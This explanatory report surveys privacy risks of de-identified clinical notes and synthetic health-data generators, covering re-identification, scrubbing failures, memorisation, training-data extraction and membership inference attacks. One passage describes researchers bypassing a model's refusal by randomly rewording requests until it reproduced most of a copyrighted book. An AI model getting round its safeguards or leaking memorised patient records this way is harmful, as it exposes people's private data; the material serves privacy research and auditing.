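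The researchers collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and removed identifiers with a program called Philter. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's ZIP area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. They held back a tenth of the patients, about 17,000, for testing.

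BERT beat chance on all six facts, even after training on only 1,000 examples. It got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. The researchers tested its borough predictions more closely by varying what it could read. On their scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| What the model read | Score for predicting the borough |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis alone | 58.57 |
| The scrubbed note | 78.35 |
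| The original note, with identifiers | 82.78 |

The small gap between the last two scores only partly supports Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the risk comes from content the law treats as safe to share. A model that could read a home address in every original note should score close to 100, so the notes probably seldom gave one, and Philter had little to remove. Philter may also have left in clues such as the name of a local clinic. The score for diagnosis alone is cleaner evidence that medical facts reveal where people live, but at 58.57 it is not far above guessing.

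The simulated attacker next tries to identify individuals. For each fact, the attacker keeps the model's best guess, or its best few, and removes everyone who doesn't fit from a patient database. The attacker then picks one of the remaining people at random. The chance of success is the chance that the right patient is still in the group, divided by the size of the group. For example, if the group contains the right patient 40% of the time and has 200 members, the attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time. Keeping more guesses makes the group more likely to include the right patient but also makes it bigger.

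Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of settings, and the best had a success rate of 0.34%, or about 1 patient in 300. An attacker who ignored the notes and assumed the most common answer for each fact would succeed at most 0.0091% of the time. Reading the scrubbed notes made the attacker about 37 times as likely to succeed.

The 0.34% success rate is too high for most real attacks. The attacker had a complete database of the patients, with all six facts correct, and had trained the model on notes from the same hospital with known answers, and few outsiders have either. The attacker was also apparently searching only the test patients, since the baseline of 0.0091% is close to the odds of picking one person at random from 17,000. If the search covered all 170,283 patients, each matched group would be about ten times larger and the success rate would fall to roughly 0.03%.

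Other features make the figure too low. After narrowing the search to a group, the attacker picks a person at random and ignores everything else in the note, including the dressage. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could use an AI agent, built on a model thousands of times larger than BERT, to check each note against web searches and social media. They didn't test this, but current models are good at that kind of research. For a patient with a common illness and no public profile, the small database probably matters more, so 0.34% overstates the danger. For the transplant patient, whose fundraising page would turn up in a search, it surely understates the danger.

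Safe Harbor would have let the hospital publish much of what BERT recovered with the note itself. The rule allows the patient's sex, the type of insurance and the year of the note. It usually also allows the first three digits of the ZIP code, which in New York City mostly identify the borough (112 is Brooklyn, for example). The danger came from combining this information with a list of patients, which Safe Harbor does nothing to prevent.

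### Is 0.34% "very small"?

The question matters only under Expert Determination, which has no numerical limit. HHS once considered setting a maximum probability, such as 0.01. According to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, HHS decided it was too early to bring mathematical precision to what it called the "art" of de-identification. The Jiang result is about a third of the 0.01 limit HHS considered.

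An expert who wanted to approve the notes could also point out that HIPAA accepts some risk, and that the attack needs a database of the hospital's own patients. Someone who has that database is probably an insider or a thief, and already knows who went to the hospital.

However, 0.34% is about 26 times the rate in the federal test, and it came from a small, old model. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the same rate would expose about 170 people in the MIMIC-IV database. They also apply it to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and get more than 800,000 people. That figure is much less convincing, because it assumes that an attacker could narrow the search for every city dweller to a list as short as the one in the experiment.

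The average risk is a bigger problem than the total because it doesn't show how the risk is spread across patients. A file in which every patient has a 0.34% chance of exposure has about the same average as a file in which 1 patient in 300 is certain to be found and the rest are safe. Most people would accept the first file, but the second would seriously harm a few patients whom the expert could have identified in advance. A competent expert could defend a 0.34% average for a research group that has no patient database and has promised not to identify anyone. For notes on the open web, where anyone could get them, the expert would need to know which patients account for the risk.

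### Identifiers that scrubbing misses

All of this assumes that the software removed the identifiers it was supposed to. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* tested that assumption in August 2026 on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Stanford's TiDE, a purpose-built scrubbing program, caught 75.9% of them, but it ran without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses. Another purpose-built program, OpenMed PII, caught 80.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best overall score, caught 96.0%.

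Even 96% leaves about two identifiers per note. Nearly a third of the ones Sonnet missed were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings, which are hard for a program to recognize without local knowledge. When the researchers described such terms in the instructions, the number it missed fell from 61 to 13. Language models are therefore the best available tool for scrubbing notes, although they also make scrubbed notes easier to attack.

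The annotators had also missed identifiers. The language models flagged 414 items that were not in the human answer key, which would normally count as mistakes by the models. An expert reviewed 49 of these and found that all were genuine identifiers. The researchers then corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreements, adding 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those notes, Sonnet's catch rate with the basic instructions fell from 97% to 85%, although its output was no worse than before. The drop would be smaller across the whole set, where disagreements were less frequent. But any scrubbing program's published score depends on an answer key that may have similar gaps.

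Not every missed identifier would violate Safe Harbor. The researchers counted staff names and pager numbers as identifiers, but HHS lets doctors' names stay. Safe Harbor does require removing patients' names and full dates, and no system in the study caught every identifier. A hospital that trains a generator on millions of scrubbed notes should therefore expect some real identifiers to remain in them.

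## How do generators come to reproduce real people's records?

A generator's training data includes any identifiers that scrubbing misses, along with every diagnosis and operation that Safe Harbor allows to stay. Although generators aren't designed to store individual charts, they store some because training optimizes them to predict each record well, and for an unusual record that can amount to memorizing it.

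### How training fits a single record

Language models and many other generators build a record one token at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training runs through the source records, usually several times, and raises the probability the model gives to each one. Some generators of structured health records work the same way, with a diagnosis code or a laboratory result in place of a word fragment.

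Training usually measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability the generator assigns to each detail, so the least probable details add the most error. Raising the probability of a common detail from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the error by 0.18. Raising the probability of a rare detail from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduces it by 6.9, about as much as making the smaller improvement in 38 ordinary records.

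Thousands of records describe middle-aged men with high blood pressure, so no single one has much influence on what the model learns about them. Only one record shows what follows the transplant patient's combination of age, ZIP area and rare disorder. With no other example to learn from, the model's best prediction after that combination is what his record contains, a heart transplant in 2023.

Image generators behave similarly. Many medical image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise gradually. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such a model can learn a common type of scan from its many examples but may memorize the few scans it has seen of a rare type, though the paper did not test this directly. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal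 images and labels for brain MRI* offers some support. Its synthetic tumours resembled training cases more closely than its synthetic healthy anatomy did, probably because each tumour has its own shape and position.

Repetition also makes a record easier to memorise, because every copy pushes the model in the same direction. *Merlin* (2026), a paper about removing duplicate text, summarises the main findings for language models. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing exact repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rises log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact ones. This is a problem for hospitals, where doctors often paste a patient's history from one note into the next and change a few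 words. A heart transplant means years of follow-up visits, so the transplant patient could be unique in the population and heavily repeated in the data.

Once a record has a high probability, ordinary use of the generator can return it. The generator draws its outputs at random according to their probabilities, and a request for a particular type of patient narrows the draw. In the extreme case of a generator that only replays its 10,000 source records, the transplant patient's record would come up about once in 10,000 draws. If the hospital had only 20 heart transplant patients, a customer who asked for heart transplants would get his record about once in 20 draws.

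### Why a good model still memorises

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Developers guard against this by testing the model on records they held back and stopping training when the results get worse. This test catches overfitting but can miss memorisation, because a model can memorise some records and still do well on new ones.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the first theoretical explanation. Feldman treats data as a mixture of many groups, a few common and most rare. Suppose 500 of the hospital's 10,000 patients each have a condition that nobody else in the data has. Each condition hardly matters alone, but together such conditions could easily account for several per cent of next year's patients. A model that ignored them would do badly on those patients, so learning each condition from its one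 example improves accuracy.

Some of the 500 records are useless, perhaps because they contain errors or describe something that will never happen again. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) explains that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from useless ones, so a model has to memorise both to reach the best possible accuracy. The argument assumes that rare groups make up a fair share of the data, such as the 5 to 10% in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). Hospital data probably meet that condition.

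Feldman's proof applies only to models that label examples, such as image classifiers, and whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. A hospital could settle for a less accurate generator, so the proof doesn't show that memorisation is unavoidable. But van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, extended Feldman's measure to generators and found that memorisation in generators also differs fundamentally from overfitting.

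A language model can memorise patient records while its performance on unseen records is still improving. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained language models to diagnose disease from 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and kept other records for testing. One model, Med-Llama-3, made ten passes through the training records. Its error on unseen records fell until the seventh pass, when its diagnoses were also most accurate, but memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. A developer who followed the standard practice of stopping when error on unseen records was lowest would therefore have had a model that had memorised a good deal of text.

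*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes memorisation caused by overfitting from memorisation caused by the data distribution itself, which can occur even in a model that has learned the distribution correctly. If an area has only one 47-year-old man with the disorder and the transplant, an accurate model of the area's patients includes him.

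### What counts as extraction

Researchers usually measure memorisation by trying to extract training data from the model. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the standard test for language models is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it produces the other 50.

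*Exact extraction* requires every token to match, while *near extraction* allows a few changes, such as a different spelling or a missing comma. Either can be tested in two ways. In the simpler test, the model always picks its most likely next token, so it gives only one answer, which passes or fails. Real users get randomly varied answers, so a better test calculates the probability that the model would produce the target. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count a success when this probability is at least one in a thousand. They applied all four combinations to OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data.

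| Test | What counts as success | Passages extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one answer | All 50 tokens match | 0.61% |
| Near, one answer | No more than five single-token edits | 1.62% |
| Exact, varied answers | An exact match at least once in 1,000 tries | 1.42% |
| Near, varied answers | A match within five edits at least once in 1,000 tries | 2.57% |

The extraction rate for the same model and text therefore differs fourfold depending on the definition. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing 50 tokens is more than luck would explain, because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.87 on average to reach it. Rates for newer Wikipedia text, which the model had never seen, stayed close to zero.

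In all these tests the researcher already has half the passage. *Prompted extraction* refers to any attack that gives the model a cue, such as the opening of a document, an instruction, or a patient's age and first few diagnoses. The attack succeeds when the output contains training data that was not in the cue. Without a cue, the attacker draws many samples and looks for copies, which is how researchers test most image generators.

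A language model's output can match parts of a book without the model having memorised them. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a paper that reported extracting up to 85–90% of a book from a language model after extra training. The criticised paper counted any run of five words that also appeared in the book, though a phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. Its prompts were detailed summaries that sometimes contained the book's own phrases, and the models wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contained. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, as real extraction, but would require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, for a valid claim of extraction.

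The 50-token minimum makes sense as proof of copying, but it would be a poor threshold for harm to patients. The transplant patient's age, area, disorder and operation fit into a dozen words, so a generator can pass every 50-token test and still reveal his identity.

### Extraction from language models

Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from a language model in 2021 and training images from diffusion models in 2023. Also in 2023, Nasr and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to get ChatGPT to output training text. AI companies later added safeguards, but it was unclear how well these worked.

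Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, so the researchers randomly scrambled the wording of the request until one version worked, and Claude then produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.

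Although the researchers mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised, most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. All four companies have released newer models since. The result shows that a model can hold a very long document almost intact and that safeguards may only hide it. It is much weaker evidence that a model would hold a discharge summary, which isn't repeated across the web as a famous book is.

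Li and colleagues' study of the Yale records is much closer to the hospital's situation. They gave a Llama 3 model part of a patient's record and checked whether its answer repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens from the record. (This is shorter than Cooper's minimum.)

| Length of the prompt | Before training on the records | After training on the records |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
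| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The model had not seen the records before training, so its 7.24% match rate must come from predictable wording or from text in the prompt. About a quarter of the later matches at 500 tokens could have the same explanation. The true share may be higher, since training also teaches a model the hospital's stock phrases, which it would then match in any patient's notes. Running the trained model on notes from patients outside the training data would show how much of the increase came from individual records.

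Matching names and dates are better evidence of copying than matching stock phrases. Li and colleagues deliberately left identifiers in their training data. In 10,000 answers, they found 3,192 items of PHI that matched the patients' notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of these items, such as ages under 90 and the names of doctors who signed reports, could legally remain in a Safe Harbor file. The researchers also read 200 answers that overlapped heavily with the notes and found 98 sensitive details outside the usual definitions of PHI. Many were mild, such as a remark that a daughter had given the medical history, but 19 concerned drug, alcohol or tobacco use.

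Removing identifiers limits what a model can memorise about a patient, but it does not stop memorisation. Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on the de-identified notes in MIMIC-III. After a 50-token prompt, it repeated 30 consecutive tokens in 15.32% of cases, compared with 0.10% for the general model Llama 2. Stock phrases probably explain part of that gap too, but the model still memorised long stretches of clinical text.

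### Extraction from medical image models

The highest copying rates come from medical scans. Dar and colleagues trained diffusion models on four sets of images and had each model generate as many images as it had trained on. They then used a second model to search for copies, including rotated or flipped ones. The table gives the results for the MONAI generators, which radiologists generally rated best for image quality.

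| Images | Number in training | Training images the model reproduced | Generated images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery CT (small 3D sections) | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI (3D) | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI (3D) | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| Chest X-ray (2D) | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The search made some mistakes. When Dar and colleagues ran it on X-rays that the generator had never seen, it flagged 5.9% of them as memorised. That is far below 32.6%, so most of the memorisation it found is real. Two experts looked at 50 of the supposed X-ray copies, and each rejected six. They judged most of the others to be copies with small differences, such as a missing blood vessel. One expert judged only 6 to be exact apart from changes like rotation or contrast, and the other judged 13 to be.

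A scan can identify a patient even without a name attached. Dar and colleagues cite earlier work that matched two X-rays of the same patient taken at different times, even though the patient's condition had changed. Anyone who had one of a patient's scans could use such a method to find a copy of another scan of that patient in a synthetic dataset.

Copying rates are sometimes lower. A generative adversarial network, a different kind of generator, produced X-rays of reasonable quality with no real copies among them. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of brain images, reviewers classed 90% of the generated CT scans as replicas but only 10% of the generated MR angiograms, which show blood vessels. A hospital can't assume that a result for one generator or type of scan applies to another.

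De-identification may even help a model to memorise. In the captions of the MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, a row of underscores marks each place where the curators removed an identifier. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, measured how strongly each part of a caption affected the images produced by the RadEdit generator. Among the most memorised captions, the underscores had the strongest effect. Dutt suggests that they are distinctive enough for the model to associate them with particular images. Deleting them from the prompt after training made little difference, because the model had already learned the link. Dutt's measure detects when a caption repeatedly produces nearly the same image, which is a sign of memorisation, but it doesn't directly compare that image with a patient's X-ray.

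### Memorisation or good medicine?

A model of health records is supposed to infer illnesses from symptoms and test results, so a correct guess about a patient doesn't by itself show that the model memorised their record. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) designed six tests to distinguish harmful memorisation from ordinary inference. They applied the tests to EHRMamba2, which continues a patient's history as a series of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a de-identified hospital database open to researchers, so they could compare its output with the real records.

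The attacker in these tests can only send prompts, and knows either nothing about the patient, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the patient's record. (Age is the only demographic detail that EHRMamba2 uses.)

In the *trajectory test*, the model received part of the history of each of 3,000 training patients and generated the next 100 codes. Longer prompts made the generated codes closer to the real histories. But the closest matches were short runs of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal values, and the model produced rare codes less often than they occurred in the data. A close match could be harmless, so the researchers then examined diagnoses whose disclosure could hurt someone.

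The *sensitivity test* covered substance abuse, serious mental illness, and infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis. The researchers removed any code directly related to the condition from each prompt, then generated hundreds of continuations per prompt. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

| Diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flagged from age alone | Flagged from 50 codes | Flags that were correct (precision) | Patients with the diagnosis who were flagged (recall) |
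|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0 | 23 | 41.1% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0 | 162 | 57.7% | 8.4% |
| Mental illness | 6.0% | 0 | 202 | 72.1% | 11.4% |

Age alone produced no flags. With 50 codes, the attacker would miss over 90% of the patients with a substance abuse diagnosis, but a flag would be right more than half the time, compared with 6.7% for a patient picked at random. An employer or insurer could use these flags to harm patients. However, the results don't show memorisation, because a good model might do equally well with patients it had never seen.

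Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two patients. One prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations. The researchers treat this as sound reasoning, since a low count makes HIV more likely. A doctor's decision to order the test is also a clue. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who left the emergency department soon after arriving. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations, and the researchers count this as a failure because they see nothing in the prompt to suggest alcohol.

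The alcohol example is less clear than the researchers suggest. Heavy drinking is a common reason for a middle-aged person to keep falling, and an emergency doctor might well suspect it too. The score was also only just above the threshold. The distinction is still right, and it is the same one that explains why a guess about a Vermonter's car was harmless. Training a second model without the patient's record would show whether the guess depended on that record, but doing this for every patient is expensive, so the researchers changed the prompt instead.

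Their *perturbation test* changes only one identifying detail in the prompt, such as the patient's age. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model had probably memorised one person's record. They checked the method on a toy model that they had programmed to produce a rare code after a certain opening. The code appeared in every output with the correct opening, but in only about 2.5% when one digit was changed. EHRMamba2, by contrast, made similar predictions at similar ages for one patient with hepatitis C and one with alcohol abuse, and the alcohol prediction became less likely at much older ages. This looks like a general pattern linking age and drinking. But changing the age wouldn't reveal memorisation triggered by a rare diagnosis, and the transplant patient's disorder identifies him far better than his age does.

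The *probing test* looked for sensitive diagnoses in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent a patient's history. It did little better than guessing. The *membership test* found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

The *subgroup test* is the most relevant to the transplant patient. The researchers prompted the model with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two cases worried them, one involving dependence on sedatives and the other a mild manic episode. Those codes already point to substance abuse and mental illness, so the model may have made its predictions without having memorized the patients' records. The model made no positive predictions for patients over 85, who also stand out in the data.

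The results are reassuring about a stranger who knows only a patient's age, but less so about someone who has part of the record. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attack requiring a dozen laboratory results poses little risk, and that someone who already has them has no reason to attack a model for more. That holds for most attackers, but an insurer may have years of routine claims and no record of a psychiatric diagnosis. Stolen records also circulate, and MIT News reports 747 large breaches of US health data in two years.

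### What raises and lowers the risk

Most studies of memorisation examine finished models, which makes it hard to tell what causes it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead trained matching pairs of language models and inserted extra text, including invented biographies, into the training data of one model in each pair. They chose at random which texts to insert and how many times each appeared, from once to 256 times. For the same number of copies, a text was easier to extract from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

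A hospital that adapts an existing language model trains it on a small set of records, passing over them several times at the very end of training. Further training on other data may not remove much of what the model memorised. Li and colleagues found that when they trained a medical model further on exam questions, it still produced most of the passages it had memorised from clinical guidelines. But much of that text was a repeated disclaimer, and a model might forget a passage faster if it appeared only once.

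The developer's choices of model size and training method also matter. Larger models memorise more. Cooper and colleagues could extract 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the smallest Llama 2 model and 4,324 from the largest, which is ten times its size. Dar and colleagues cut the share of X-rays their model reproduced from 32.6% to 5.6% by showing it flipped and slightly rotated versions during training. With the coronary scans, the same method cut the share only from 40.5% to 36.0%, and it sometimes made the images worse.

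For the transplant patient, the safest generator would be a fairly small one trained briefly on records from many hospitals, with repeated notes removed. Other hospitals might have patients like him, so his record would no longer be the only example. Releasing a fixed file of synthetic records would also be safer than letting customers query the generator.

More training data can lower the average patient's risk of being memorised even as the total number of memorised records rises. When Dar and colleagues increased the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 X-rays and kept the number of passes over the data the same, the share that the model memorised fell from about half to under a fifth, but the number rose from about 2,700 to 3,500.

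## Can someone tell from synthetic data whose records were used?

Membership inference, which means working out whether a given person's record was in the source data, can succeed even if the generator copied no records. If training on a patient's record changed the synthetic data even slightly, someone who has the record may be able to detect the change. Researchers rely heavily on such attacks to measure how much information synthetic data leaks.

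Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, describe the standard experiment as a game. A researcher trains a generator, publishes its synthetic data, and flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training data or one from somebody who was left out. The attacker then says which it is. Guessing is right half the time, so if the attacker does reliably better, the synthetic data contain information about who was in the source records.

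### When membership is the secret

Suppose an HIV clinic trains a generator on its patients' records and publishes the output. Everyone in the source records has HIV, so anyone who works out that a particular man's record was used learns his diagnosis, even if the published data has no column for it. The inference would be weaker if the clinic had included people who only came for a test, but most of them would still not want their employer to make it. Cancer registries and drug trials raise the same problem.

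The attacker must already know a good deal about the target, because the attack compares the target's record with the synthetic data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an insurer that checks an applicant against a local hospital's synthetic cancer dataset. The insurer could have the applicant's age, home area and routine blood tests on file without knowing about the cancer. Experiments usually give the attacker the target's complete record, so they overstate the risk from people who know only parts of it.

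### What the attacker can see

An attacker with *no-box* access has only the released synthetic file. An attacker with black-box access can also query the generator, and one with white-box access can see its internal numbers. A hospital that publishes one file and deletes the generator allows only no-box access.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that several papers use "black-box" when the attacker sees only the synthetic file, so a reader has to check what each attacker had.

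An attacker's background knowledge matters as much as access. They may have *reference data*, meaning real records of similar people, perhaps from a public research database or another hospital. They may also know which kind of generator the hospital used, without having the generator itself.

### Training generators with and without the target

An attacker who knows what kind of generator the hospital used can train similar ones, called shadow models, to test whether the transplant patient was in the source records. The attacker trains, say, 50 on reference data alone and another 50 on the same data plus the patient's record. Each shadow model produces a synthetic dataset, which the attacker reduces to a list of statistics such as averages and counts. The attacker then trains a classifier on these statistics to recognise which datasets came from generators trained with the patient's record,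 and runs it on the synthetic data the hospital released. If the record tends to change the synthetic data, for example by adding a few middle-aged transplant recipients, the classifier can learn to detect the change.

*Synthetic Data -- Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) used this method to test the claim that synthetic data avoid the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. It compared several generators with traditional anonymisation and found that the synthetic data offered no better trade-off, because they either failed to stop the attacks or lost too much of their value. The results were also harder to predict than with traditional anonymisation, where someone who deletes a column knows what has been removed. Nobody can tell in advance which features of the source records a generator will keep, or which patients it will therefore expose.

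Shadow models take a lot of computation because each new target needs its own set. With 50 models per set, testing 1,000 patients means training 50,050 generators, including one set without any target, which the attacker can reuse. Ward, Wang and Cheng also consider the attack unrealistic, because a hospital can defeat it by keeping the details of its generator secret. Secrecy is sensible but fragile, because researchers who use the synthetic data will want to know how the hospital made them, and if that information comes out later, the risk from files already released goes up. The attacker may not need separate reference data either. *Synthetic is all you need* (2023) shows how to mount such attacks using the synthetic data instead.

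### Comparing densities

Van Breugel and colleagues designed a cheaper attack called DOMIAS, which requires no knowledge of the generator. It uses the synthetic file and some reference data to calculate a score for the target's record *x*:

score(*x*) = density of synthetic data at *x* ÷ density of reference data at *x*

Density here means how common records like *x* are. Suppose about 1 in 50 synthetic patients resembles a certain man with high blood pressure, and so does about 1 in 50 real patients in the reference data. His score is 1, which gives no reason to think the generator was trained on his record. Now suppose that, judging by the reference data, 1 in 10 million real patients resembles the transplant patient, but 1 in 10,000 synthetic patients does. His score is 1,000, most likely because the generator learned from his record.

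Earlier attacks used only the numerator of this fraction. They looked for places where synthetic records were plentiful, so they gave ordinary patients high scores and rare patients low ones, which made rare patients seem the safest. Van Breugel and colleagues showed that this was misleading, using a private dataset of about 40,000 heart failure patients. A small cluster of these patients took a particular type of blood pressure drug. DOMIAS was significantly more accurate on this cluster than on the patients as a whole, while most of the older attacks made the cluster look less vulnerable than everyone else.

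The older attacks had also made synthetic data in general look safe. In a 2020 competition, no attacker beat random guessing on even half of the datasets. A successful attack proves a privacy failure, but the data may still not be private if an attack fails. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore warn that their own attack, DOMIAS, "should not be used as a certificate for data privacy".

DOMIAS detects areas overcrowded with synthetic records, but that doesn't necessarily mean one person's record caused the crowding. If the hospital is a regional transplant centre and the reference data come from ordinary hospitals, every transplant recipient will get a high score, including those who were never in the source records.

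Ward, Wang and Cheng tried to get closer to the real question with an attack called Gen-LRA. The attacker first estimates densities from the reference data alone, then adds the target's record and estimates them again. The score is the change in how probable the nearby synthetic records look:

score(*x*) = log P(synthetic records near *x*, given reference data plus *x*) − log P(the same records, given reference data alone)

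If adding the transplant patient makes the ten closest synthetic records much less surprising, his record was probably used to produce them. Using ten records instead of one combines weak evidence from several imperfect copies. This reduces the transplant centre problem but doesn't remove it, because adding any real transplant recipient would also make many synthetic recipients less surprising.

A simulation shows when the extra records help. Ward, Wang and Cheng built artificial datasets in which some or all synthetic records were copies of training records, with varying amounts of blur. With almost no blur, DOMIAS and a simple attack based on the distance to the closest synthetic record did about as well as Gen-LRA. With moderate blur, those two attacks became much weaker, but Gen-LRA still worked. When every synthetic record was a moderately blurred copy, Gen-LRA identified about 40% of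 the training records with no false alarms, roughly four times as many as DOMIAS. With heavy blur, no attack did better than guessing.

Gen-LRA was the best of nine attacks on only 38.6% of 1,525 synthetic datasets made by real generators. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that across 57 source datasets, the most successful single attack came first in only 16.2% of runs. A hospital therefore learns very little from seeing one attack fail. Combining several attacks gave more dependable results.

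### Average scores and exposed outliers

Most papers summarise an attack by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of the training data than to a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

AUC is an average over everyone, so it can hide the complete exposure of a few people. Suppose a generator trained on 10,000 patients exposes 200 of them completely, so that their scores are higher than any non-member's, and reveals nothing about the other 9,800. The AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, even though the attacker can identify 200 patients with certainty.

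A better measure for this purpose is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The researcher sets the attack's threshold high enough that it wrongly flags very few non-members, perhaps 1 in 1,000, and counts the share of members it still catches. In the imaginary example that share is about 2%, so the 200 patients show up in the result.

Even this measure depends on which patients the researcher tests. If only one patient in 10,000 is badly exposed, a random sample of 1,000 will probably miss them. *Achilles' Heels* (2023) argues that finding the vulnerable records matters as much as the attack itself, because researchers can test only a few people with attacks that need a lot of computation. It proposes a simple way to select the vulnerable records beforehand.

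### How sure can the attacker be?

Suppose an attack correctly flags 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. Whether the attacker should believe a positive result depends on how likely the person was to be a member in the first place.

If 1 in 100 of 100,000 candidates is a member, the attack flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so a flagged person is a member about 50% of the time. If half the candidates are members, the attack flags 5,000 members and only 50 non-members, so a flagged person is a member about 99% of the time.

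| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |

In each row, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 100, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Someone who ran the attack on every man in a city to find the HIV clinic's patients would mostly accuse men who aren't patients, and the accusation could still harm them. But an employer who already suspects that a man attends the clinic starts from much higher odds, and a flag could make the employer nearly certain. The transplant patient is in a similar position because his fundraising page may name the hospital. If the hospital trained its generator on most of its patients, an attacker would think him a likely member before running any attack.

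The attacker also has to choose a threshold for flagging a record as one that was used. Researchers can measure the false-positive rate because they know which records were used. A real attacker usually lacks that information and may not know how much to trust a flag.

### Results for tables

*Synth-MIA* is a software library of 13 attacks, which Ward, Lin and colleagues tested on 48 public datasets and nine kinds of generator. The attacker had no-box access, plus reference data for some attacks. For each synthetic dataset, the researchers kept the best result from any attack. The table shows the averages of these best results for five of the generators.

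| Generator | AUC | Members caught with no false positives | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer (language model) | 0.594 | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 0.569 | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| TVAE (autoencoder) | 0.551 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| CT-GAN (adversarial network) | 0.544 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| PATEGAN (adversarial network with differential privacy) | 0.536 | 2.7% | 3.8% |

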